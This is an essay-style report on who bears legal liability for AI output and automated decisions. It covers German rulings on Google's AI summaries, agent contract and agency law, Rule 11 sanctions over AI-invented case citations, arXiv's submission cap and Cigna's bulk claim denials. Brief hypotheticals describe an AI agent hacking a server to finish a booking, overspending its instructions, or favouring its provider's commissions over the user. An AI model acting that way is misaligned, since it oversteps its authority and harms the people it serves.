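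The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the Berlin approach more realistic and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement could lead to overly restrictive moderation. The two courts applied different areas of law, though, and the Munich approach seems stronger for false accusations. The websites the overview drew on had never accused the publisher of anything, so the publisher could not sue them. If Google had to act only on obvious errors, the publisher might have had nobody to sue over an accusation that took some work to disprove.

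A third court has since ruled against Google. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a doctor learned from a colleague in August 2026 that AI Mode, another of Google's search features, attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that belonged to a different former professor. The doctor complained the same day, but Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September did not help, and searches with other terms produced similar text. The regional court in Aachen then issued an interim injunction, as *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reported in early October.

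### Contracts that no human read

Air Canada's chatbot and Google's summaries only produced text, but an AI agent can also buy things. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, covers such purchases. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act or respond without a human reviewing what it does. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human.

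The drafters wrote this rule for programs with fixed instructions, such as an online shop's ordering system. In their official comments, they noted that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them. However, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

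Under both sets of rules, the travel firm whose agent bought 300 tickets for the wrong week probably has a valid contract. The UNCITRAL provision would probably not help the firm, because an airline has no reason to know when a client's conference takes place. The firm would have a better chance if the agent had bought 300 seats for the same passenger, which any airline should find odd. But the airline may also be using a program, and then someone has to decide what a program "should have known", as happened in *Quoine*.

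These rules determine whether the buyer and seller have a contract. They give much less guidance on who should bear the loss on the buyer's side if the agent came from another company. Schneier raises this problem about a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that shop for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility when its AI buys something the customer does not want. The customer could be bound by the contract with the shop and have to recover the money from the agent's supplier, under terms that the supplier wrote.

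### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Agency law is much older than computers. Under it, a person (the principal) can authorise another (the agent) to act for them, and what the agent does with that authority binds the principal. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do, or what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. Apparent authority covers what an outsider could reasonably believe the agent was allowed to do, based on the principal's behaviour. It protects outsiders because they cannot see the principal's private instructions.

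Suppose the travel firm's clerk had told a human assistant to spend no more than $200 a ticket, and the assistant spent $400. The assistant had no actual authority to spend that much. But if the firm had given the assistant its account and company card, the airline could reasonably believe the purchase was authorised, and the firm would have to pay. The firm could then try to recover the excess from the assistant, or fire them.

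An AI agent with the same login and card as a human agent looks just as authorised to the airline. But the firm cannot recover its losses from the AI agent or deter it with the threat of dismissal. Agency law would still protect outsiders, but its protections for the principal against a disobedient agent would have no effect.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an AI system cannot be an agent in this sense because an agent must be a person. In its example of a child who shops on a parent's computer, the child may be the parent's agent, but the computer is not. Some scholars object that an agent does not need full legal capacity, since children can bind their parents to contracts that the children could not make for themselves. Seng and Tan (2021) reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* that even a child has to understand enough to consent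 to the role and carry it out. They would treat the system as an instrument, so that whatever it does is the act of the person using it.

Seng and Tan argue partly from the claim that the AI of 2021 had no real autonomy. That claim is much less convincing now that agents plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. The rest of their argument is stronger, because being able to plan a trip does not make an agent able to owe duties or pay debts. *Moffatt* also fits the instrument theory better than agency law, since Rivers treated the chatbot as part of a website.

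The instrument theory can be harsher on users than agency law, however. Under agency law, a principal can escape a deal that the agent had no authority to make if the outsider should have realised this. The instrument theory has no such exception, because it treats everything the booking agent does as the firm's own act. The firm is therefore bound even by a purchase that no sensible airline would have thought it wanted, unless another rule, such as the law of mistake or the UNCITRAL provision, releases it. Courts will probably need a limit of this kind, and it may closely resemble apparent authority.

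Schneier reaches a similar result with simpler reasoning. He argues that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hired human writers would be liable for their inaccurate summaries. If it could avoid that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace the writers even if the AI did worse work. This is a good argument for making the company pay, but it does not depend on the AI being a legal agent.

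### An agent with several masters

A human agent owes the principal loyalty. An estate agent selling a house must not take a secret payment from the buyer, and can be sued for doing so. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference, argues that AI agents cannot offer this kind of loyalty because too many parties control them. One company trains the model, another may host it and add its own instructions, and a third builds a product around it before the user types a request. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that some of this control is desirable, because an AI agent with undivided loyalty to its user would obey illegal or harmful commands. Developers' safety rules therefore have to override the user's wishes. But the same arrangement would let a provider make an agent serve the provider's commercial interests, for instance by favouring hotels that pay it a commission.

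The paper considers several ways of assigning the roles. In one example, a fictional literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch a new author's book to publishers. The AI can't be the author's agent, because it is not a person. It can't be LitAI's subagent either, because a subagent would have to be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests above LitAI's. LitAI is therefore the author's agent and is fully responsible for what its AI does.

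This is a sensible answer for LitAI, which offers to represent authors, but it fits other cases less well. If a traveller uses an airline's own booking agent, the AI acts for the airline and the traveller is a third party, however helpful the AI seems. If a programmer uses an AI tool to update a blog, the tool works under the programmer's name and, according to the paper, there is no agency relationship. Users could easily mistake one of these arrangements for another. Even a provider that counts as the user's agent can often reduce its duties by contract. Its terms of service may cap damages, require arbitration or bar class actions.

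Vicarious liability is also hard to apply to AI systems supplied by another company. An employer is generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, including some things it told them not to do, but not for what they do on private business. It is generally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor. Even if courts set aside the English objection that an AI commits no wrong for anyone else to be liable for, they would have to decide whether a rented AI agent is more like an employee or a contractor. A travel firm would presumably prefer to have it treated as a contractor, to avoid liability. Courts would also have to decide what counts as private business for an agent, since one that breaks into a server to finish a booking has broken the law but is still doing the task it was given.

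Treating the system's output as the company's own act avoids these questions. Rivers held Air Canada liable without asking who had built its chatbot. The Munich court's reasoning may not apply quite as easily to a company that rents its AI. One of the court's reasons was that only Google could influence the AI's algorithms, and a restaurant that puts a rented chatbot on its website has little influence over the model. But the court's other reason was that Google chose to offer the AI to its users, and the restaurant made the same choice for its customers.

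### California's rule against blaming the AI

California has put part of this into statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. If Moffatt had sued in California in 2026, the airline could not have argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

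The law creates no new ground for suing. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim, including carelessness if the claim is for negligence. The defendant can still bring evidence that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was partly at fault. Because the law covers both developers and users, it does not determine which of them should pay.

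Much depends on how courts separate the forbidden argument from the permitted ones. A company cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent hacked the server on its own, but it can apparently still argue that a careful company would not have foreseen an agent hacking a server. The main evidence for that might be that the agent acted on its own. In IMDA's hypothetical about Alice and her hacking assistant, a Californian court could therefore still leave the victims uncompensated, even if no one blamed the AI.

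The rule is more useful against companies that would otherwise use an AI's autonomy to confuse a judge or jury, or to pressure an unrepresented customer into giving up. It is also easy to apply, because a court can strike out the argument without hearing evidence about how the AI works. Legislators who want victims to be paid even when nobody was careless would also need to adopt strict liability or change product liability law.

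### Sixteen thousand errors a second

Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent and more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search shows a summary. If only one in ten did, there would still be about 1,600 errors a second. Even at that lower volume, Google would need about 475,000 people reading at any given moment, or about 1.4 million across three shifts, to spend thirty seconds checking each summary before it appeared.

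Treating the output as Google's own act requires none of these people. The court attributes the five-hundred-billionth summary to Google as easily as the first, and leaves the company to decide whether to improve the model, add automatic checks, show fewer summaries or pay for the harm. The Munich court suggested one such check, saying that Google could compare a summary with the pages behind it. That would have caught the claims about the publisher, which the linked pages did not support.

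The court also considered a compromise, under which Google would have to check a statement only after someone complained. It did not need to decide this, because the publisher had complained twice. But it rejected limiting the duty to obvious violations, which Grünecker thinks could matter more to search engines than the question of whose words the summaries are. Under the compromise, the work would grow with the number of complaints, which is far smaller than the number of summaries, so a company could hire enough people to do it. The Munich and Aachen cases suggest that Google would have to handle complaints better than it did, since it sent one complainant to a different form and told the other that it would do nothing.

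Attributing an AI's statements to a company does not identify a named person in charge. Rivers did not ask which employee had approved the chatbot. The Munich order comes closest, because Google's managers could face detention if the company defies it, but that threat applies only to a short list of statements that a court has already forbidden. A new false accusation against the publisher in a summary would presumably require a new case.

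The weakest point of holding the company liable is that somebody has to sue. Moffatt spent fifteen months pursuing $812, and most people would have given up or taken the $200 coupon that Air Canada says it offered. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 10,000 customers, who each lose $650. The harm is $6.5 million, but if ten of them sue and win, the company pays $6,500 in damages and has little reason to fix the chatbot. Group lawsuits could recover the rest, unless the company's terms of service forbid them.

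People with more at stake are more likely to sue. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued in Ontario after Google's AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender, and the case was still pending in June 2026. But victims can't sue over a summary they don't know about. The doctor in Aachen learned of his supposed conviction only because a colleague had seen it, and an employer or patient who read the same summary might have gone elsewhere without telling him why.

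## Lawyers who sign filings written by AI

Moffatt and the Munich publisher won their cases without anyone naming an employee who should have stopped the false statements. Lawyers work under a stricter rule. A particular human must check and sign every document filed in an American federal court, and a judge can punish that person if the document turns out to be baseless because they did not check it. This is probably the closest thing in existing law to per-action accountability.

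Federal courts have required lawyers to sign their filings since 1938. They have had to apply that rule to lawyers who can produce a brief in minutes with AI since 2023.

### What the signature certifies

*Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign each paper in a civil case. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer or party promptly signs it.

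By filing the paper, the signer certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. The signer also certifies that the paper's factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and that its denials of the other side's claims are similarly justified. Citing an invented precedent violates the certification about legal arguments.

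The signer certifies that the paper is right to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so a lawyer who checked carefully and still made a mistake has not broken the rule. The circumstances include how much time the signer had and whether they had to rely on another lawyer.

Good intentions are not enough, however. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1991, a publisher had accused a competitor of copying its directory and pointed to ten entries that it said contained errors it had planted. A judge's law clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten had no errors. The Court upheld sanctions against the publisher because its president had signed without a reasonable inquiry. The standard is therefore much like negligence. Checking that a case exists takes minutes, so it is hard to think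 of circumstances that would excuse a lawyer for not doing it.

An opponent who wants a sanction must first send the motion to the signer and wait 21 days, and cannot file it if the signer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time. A judge who notices the problem can instead order the signer to explain, without the 21-day wait. The judge may sanction the lawyer and, if so, must normally hold the law firm jointly responsible. The sanction can be a penalty paid to the court, an order to do something or, if the opponent asked for it, the opponent's legal fees. It must go no further than needed to deter the signer and others in a similar position.

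The 21-day period encourages people to correct their mistakes, but it also leaves much of the checking to opponents. A lawyer who filed many papers without reading them could withdraw only those that opponents objected to, as long as no judge noticed first.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to a six-month suspension

The first well-known case began when a passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injury on an international flight. Avianca moved the case to a federal court in New York where the passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not practise. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, became the lawyer of record and signed the filings, while Schwartz kept writing them, as Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* recounts. Schwartz used ChatGPT for research without understanding that it could invent cases. On 1 March 2023 LoDuca filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist.

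Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases two weeks later. In April the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce them, and LoDuca filed what looked like the texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The truth began to emerge only on 25 May. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. He wrote that using AI was not "inherently improper", but that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" in ensuring that their filings are accurate (both quoted in LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023)).

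Because Castel had raised the matter himself, his circuit required him to find bad faith as well as carelessness. He found it partly in how the lawyers behaved after they had been warned. According to Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, he would not have sanctioned them if they had admitted the truth at once. The *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* states only that the record "now would look quite different" if they had.

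LoDuca took the blame for research he had not done, and his position resembles that of a junior engineer whose company puts their name on every call an agent makes. But LoDuca had read none of the cases he cited, and he could have looked them up or refused to sign. The engineer may not be able to check the agent's calls or refuse to have their name put on them. The signature rule seems fair to lawyers largely because the signer can check the document before anyone relies on it.

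Judges also consider, to some extent, the circumstances in which a lawyer signed. In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke the rules of professional conduct with a brief that cited fake authorities, but the judge fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third, the local counsel, had said he received the filing at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

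The heaviest penalties have grown since *Mata*. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, finds that the largest sum in an American case involving a lawyer is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case with orders in December 2025 and March 2026. That is about 22 times the penalty in *Mata*, although the sums Vaquill compares can include the other side's legal fees. The court found that deleting the fake cases but keeping the statements of law that rested on them did not correct the filing, and called it a coverup.

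In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The suspension probably cost them far more than the fine. Like Castel, the court indicated that it might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing.

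The typical penalty has not grown in the same way. Vaquill found 158 American entries that involved a lawyer and recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*.

### What the count of cases shows about deterrence

The figures come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It covers decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which the use of AI was only alleged. Most of the material is fake citations, but the list also includes false quotations and real cases that the filing misdescribes.

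The list had 116 cases on 25 May 2025, when Willison wrote about it in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 212 by mid-July. It had around 700 in January 2026 and 1,633 in late June, according to freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing*. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, about 19 times the May 2025 figure.

The publicity around *Mata* clearly did not stop all lawyers from making the same mistake, though Willison, a software developer, had guessed in 2023 that it would "inoculate" them. American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

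Ignorance explains some of the early cases, including Schwartz's, but is a much weaker explanation now. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his own firm's subcommittee on AI. When he learned that the quotations in his brief were invented, he filed a correction that only removed the quotation marks and still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. System-level accountability is meant to encourage such precautions, yet nobody had read the cases properly.

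Most of the American entries on the list in October, 885 of 1,492, involved people representing themselves. They sign under Rule 11 too, but they have no licence to lose, so the threat of professional discipline can't have much effect on them. Many also could not pay a large fine.

The signature rule has not stopped people from filing papers they haven't checked, but it may still deter some of them. We can't tell, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Suppose that lawyers once filed 10,000 AI-assisted papers a year, of which one in a hundred contained a fake case, and now file a million, of which one in a thousand does. They would have become ten times more careful, but the courts would see 1,000 bad filings a year instead of 100. The use of AI has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96 percent of law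 firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. There is no similar figure for the share of filings written with AI.

People have also become better at finding the fakes. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for them, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. The Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers free tools for comparing AI's work with real court records. Better detection makes the count rise even if lawyers' behaviour stays the same. In the longer run it should also deter lawyers from filing fakes, since a lawyer who expects the other side to check every citation has a good reason to check them first.

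The count also depends on who is counting. Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026, while a few days later the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Charlotin's list grew by about five or six cases a day in the first half of 2026 and by about five a day from then until October. The steady pace could mean that the problem has stopped getting worse, or it may only reflect how fast the list's maintainers can work, since freeCodeCamp reports that they cannot keep up with new cases.

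The UNC librarians point out that the lists contain only the cases in which someone got caught and a court wrote about it. The missing cases are probably not a random sample. A quick search can show that a cited case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to notice that the brief subtly misdescribes it.

The rule is good at identifying someone to hold liable. Of the list's 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 do not include the name of the AI tool. The courts could still deal with those cases, because the signer is responsible for the document however they produced it. Lawyers can't pass the blame to a respected supplier either. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer had used a Westlaw research product, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk of error remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

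Each case still takes up somebody's time. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers had to search for decisions that didn't exist, and the judge had to issue several orders and hold a hearing over one brief. Courts sometimes make the offender pay for the time others spent. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge, after imposing case-ending sanctions on a lawyer, ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI. Such payments compensate the people who did the checking but don't provide more judges to handle these cases.

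The Florida Supreme Court has tried to make signers responsible for checking citations. In May 2026 it amended the state's rules to require filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. This makes the duty harder to overlook, but a lawyer who signs a filing without reading it can sign the verification without reading it too. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what the signature means. Adding a verification may not change that.

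### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Scientists have a similar problem. Researchers post papers, known as preprints, on the website arXiv before other scientists have formally reviewed them. Under arXiv's policy, everyone who signs a paper as an author takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were generated. Authors may use AI if they disclose any significant use. Volunteer moderators with expertise in each field check that a submission meets basic standards before it appears, but they don't review it as a journal would.

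arXiv has its own version of Rule 11 sanctions. Since May 2026, authors have risked a year's suspension if they submit unchecked text from a language model. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", as CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. Examples include references to papers that do not exist and notes that the model left behind, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. These are good signs that no author read the paper closely. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale (Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026)).

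The ban also doesn't stop papers that are accurate and properly referenced but hardly worth reading. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). arXiv reported a rise in "thin papers of narrow scope" and in papers that split a single study into several. Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

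On 1 October 2026 arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two new papers a calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific submitters, but they had done so case by case.

Boboris explains that before AI there was a "practical limit" on how many papers a person could produce. The same was true of legal briefs. Someone who spends three months writing a paper has to read it many times, so the work of writing limited how much people could sign and made it likely that they knew what they were signing. AI removes both effects. Making authors responsible for everything they submit does not restore the limit, because a person can accept responsibility for a hundred papers as quickly as for one.

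A quota on submissions makes proper checking possible again. A researcher who needs three days to check an AI-written paper properly can check two in a month, but not forty. If the quota is low enough, nobody can claim they had too much to read, so punishing them for what they missed becomes more reasonable. A quota is also very easy to enforce, since a computer can count submissions without anyone judging their quality.

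A submission limit cannot make authors check their papers, though. They can still submit two unread papers a month. arXiv also chose its limit mainly to protect its moderators, and calls it a stopgap while it improves its tools and procedures. If authors also read their papers more carefully, that will be a useful side effect.

*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions rose to a record 42,152 in the first month of the cap, about 4 percent more than in September. One month is not much evidence, and the number might have been higher without the cap. Submissions could rise under the cap because it does not limit how many people submit, and about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach that total. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the astronomer Peter Coles, who blogs as telescoper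 (2026), expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints, argues that businesses that mass-produce fake papers can rotate submitters in the same way, so the cap mostly hurts honest people. For example, a laboratory may have three papers ready after two years of work, or a student may want to post several thesis chapters before a deadline. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance, and she expects authors to hold back unusual work as a result. She also argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors. Scientists who use AI well, she says, will have more worth sharing than the old pace of writing allowed.

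Her alternative is to have machines do more of the checking. Authors would attach their data, code and a record of what the AI did, and software would test whether it could recompute the statistics and whether the figures matched the data. Well-documented submissions would go through quickly, and the others would wait for a closer look. If the software works, this seems better than a permanent cap, because checking could grow with the number of papers. But it would change the author's responsibility to having good evidence and running good tests, and the author might never read every line. arXiv also has to handle the papers it receives before such a system exists, and a fairer cap for that period might give more slots to authors with a good record, or stop counting papers that moderators rejected in good-faith disputes over scope.

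Legislators could set a quota on how many AI agent actions one Responsible Individual may answer for. If the quota were 200 actions a day, a company whose agents took three million a day would need 15,000 such people. It would be tempted to do what Avasthi expects of the paper mills and put forward employees who lend their names without checking anything. If the 15,000 did check every action, the company would lose most of what it gained from using agents, which is the objection Matthias raised to giving each machine its own human expert. A quota makes more sense for rare and serious actions, such as filing a lawsuit or changing a firewall, because a person has time to check each one.

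## Insurance denials and foreclosure papers signed in bulk

A lawyer who signs a brief without reading it usually could have read it, but in a large company the employer decides how many papers each employee has to sign. If the number is high enough, a law that requires a human decision may produce only rubber-stamping, which is approval without the time or information needed to judge. This happened at American mortgage companies in the years before 2010, and a pending lawsuit alleges that it also happened at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers.

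### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in autumn 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. ProPublica, investigating with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that she had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

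She was using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it accepts each test or treatment. If a claim does not match the list, software marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

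Before PxDx, a nurse and then a medical director reviewed a claim before it was denied. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often saved money by paying small bills without question. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost even $200, Cigna would have lost money by denying those claims. The legal requirement for a doctor's decision had therefore protected patients partly by making small denials too expensive, and bulk signing removed that protection. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, argued that having doctors review each denial would add administrative costs, and that everyone gains when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care.

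Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that nobody is refused care, because the reviews happen after treatment. In a later court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it contends that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

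This may be a reasonable defence for some claims. If the only issue is whether a code appears on a list, a doctor has little else to read. But the doctor then only repeats the software's comparison, and can't notice when the list is wrong for a particular patient. Van Terheyden's first appeal went to a second Cigna doctor, who upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without the test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

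### Whether pushing a button counts as deciding

Several patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also required a licensed professional to make such denials, and Drozd reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. Because a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true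 when ruling on a motion to dismiss, Drozd made no finding about how long Cigna's doctors really took.

The patients have had more trouble recovering money for a bad process. Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because, by Cigna's account, they could not point to anything in their plans that required coverage. A denial can be correct even if the doctor never looked at the claim. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills and they had no evidence to the contrary. The surviving claims are about how Cigna made its decisions, and the remedy Drozd most clearly accepted is an order to change the process.

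The case is moving slowly. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to request to represent a class. The schedule at that time set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began.

In a similar case, the federal Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without judging the medical necessity of each one, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The administrator settled, and a fund now compensates patients for improper denials.

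### What California's SB 1120 requires

The California Legislature responded to such systems with *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025. Under the bill, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. State law already reserved these denials for such professionals when Cigna was using PxDx. The bill added that they must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

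A doctor who signs fifty denials without opening a file clearly does not meet that standard. The statute sets maximum times for a review, generally five business days for a decision about future care and 72 hours if the patient's life or health is in serious danger. But it sets no minimum time, and it does not limit how many denials one doctor may sign. The state can fine a health plan for each failure, a wilful violation by the plan is a crime, and regulators may inspect the software.

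The law also requires a plan that denies a request to give the patient's doctor written notice with the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. That professional resembles the Responsible Individual in the API Liability proposal. The requirement works well if the professional makes a few denials a day, but Cigna's busiest medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If doctors had called her about one in twenty of those denials, for five minutes each, the calls would have taken about 500 hours, more than a full-time employee works in two months.

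Other states word the review requirement differently. Arizona law now requires a medical director to "individually review" each denial based on medical necessity, to exercise independent medical judgment, and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that most of the state laws he had seen require a human to sign off without making clear how much review is enough. He also warned that people tend to grow lazy over time and accept whatever the computer suggests. According to Skeete in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, a bill in Congress is meant to counter that habit by forbidding insurers to presume that an AI's output is valid.

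Another problem with laws that mention only AI is that companies can dispute whether their software counts as AI. Cigna's chief executive told Congress in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", and in its answer to the lawsuit Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is even an "algorithm". Software can match codes against a list without anything most people would call AI. California avoids this dispute because its law also covers any "other software tool".

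State laws also do not apply to most people with insurance through an employer. KFF explains that most of these workers are in plans that the employer funds itself, and that a federal law, ERISA, generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) calls ERISA's own remedies "notoriously limited".

### Ten thousand affidavits a month

The mortgage companies had less advanced software but a similar problem. In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. The lender usually proves the debt with an affidavit, in which an employee swears, from personal knowledge or the company's records, that the borrower owes the money. When the housing market collapsed after 2007, the companies that managed mortgages needed far more affidavits and had small teams of people sign them by hand. People later called this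 "robo-signing".

Jeffrey Stephan led such a team at GMAC Mortgage. He testified in December 2009 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. When a lawyer for Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine, questioned him in June 2010, Stephan said that he checked some of the figures but did not read the rest of what he swore to, and that no notary watched him sign. Erica Johnson-Seck, an executive at the bank OneWest, testified in 2009 that she signed about 750 documents a week and spent no more than 30 seconds on each.

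The practice became a national scandal in autumn 2010, and several large lenders suspended foreclosures. They maintained that nearly all of the borrowers had stopped paying, much as Cigna maintains that PxDx identifies claims the company has a right to deny. The lenders may have been right about most borrowers, but the affidavits were meant to let a judge find the exceptions. A judge who receives a sworn statement of the debt and no reply from the homeowner has little reason to look further.

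### Who paid and who went to prison

The companies paid nearly all of the money. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent Ally, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was help for borrowers, such as reduced debts. About $1.5 billion went to people who had lost their homes, who received roughly $1,480 each. Borrowers did not have to prove that their own foreclosure was wrong, so the settlement could pay nearly a million people.

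Checking each foreclosure afterwards turned out to be as hard to do at scale as checking it beforehand. In 2011 federal bank regulators ordered mortgage companies to hire consultants to examine individual foreclosures and work out who had suffered harm. The consultants charged well over a billion dollars before the regulators ended most of the reviews in January 2013 and had the companies pay about four million borrowers according to broad categories instead.

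Very few individuals went to prison. The best-known is Lorraine Brown, who ran DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders. Her employees signed other people's names on more than a million documents and falsely notarised them. She pleaded guilty to a federal conspiracy charge and received a five-year sentence in 2013. DocX's parent company, Lender Processing Services, paid $35 million to settle the federal criminal investigation. In Nevada, prosecutors charged two of the parent company's title officers with 606 counts over a similar scheme, but a judge dismissed the case because of how the prosecutors had handled the grand jury.

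Prosecutors never charged Stephan. The judge in the Maine case found that the affidavit was submitted in bad faith and awarded Bradbury her legal costs, but Stephan did not have to pay them. Brown had organised a forgery, which is much easier to prosecute than signing one's own name too quickly. To convict Stephan of perjury, a prosecutor would have had to prove that he knew his statements were false, and Stephan could have replied that he thought the records were accurate and that signing was his job.

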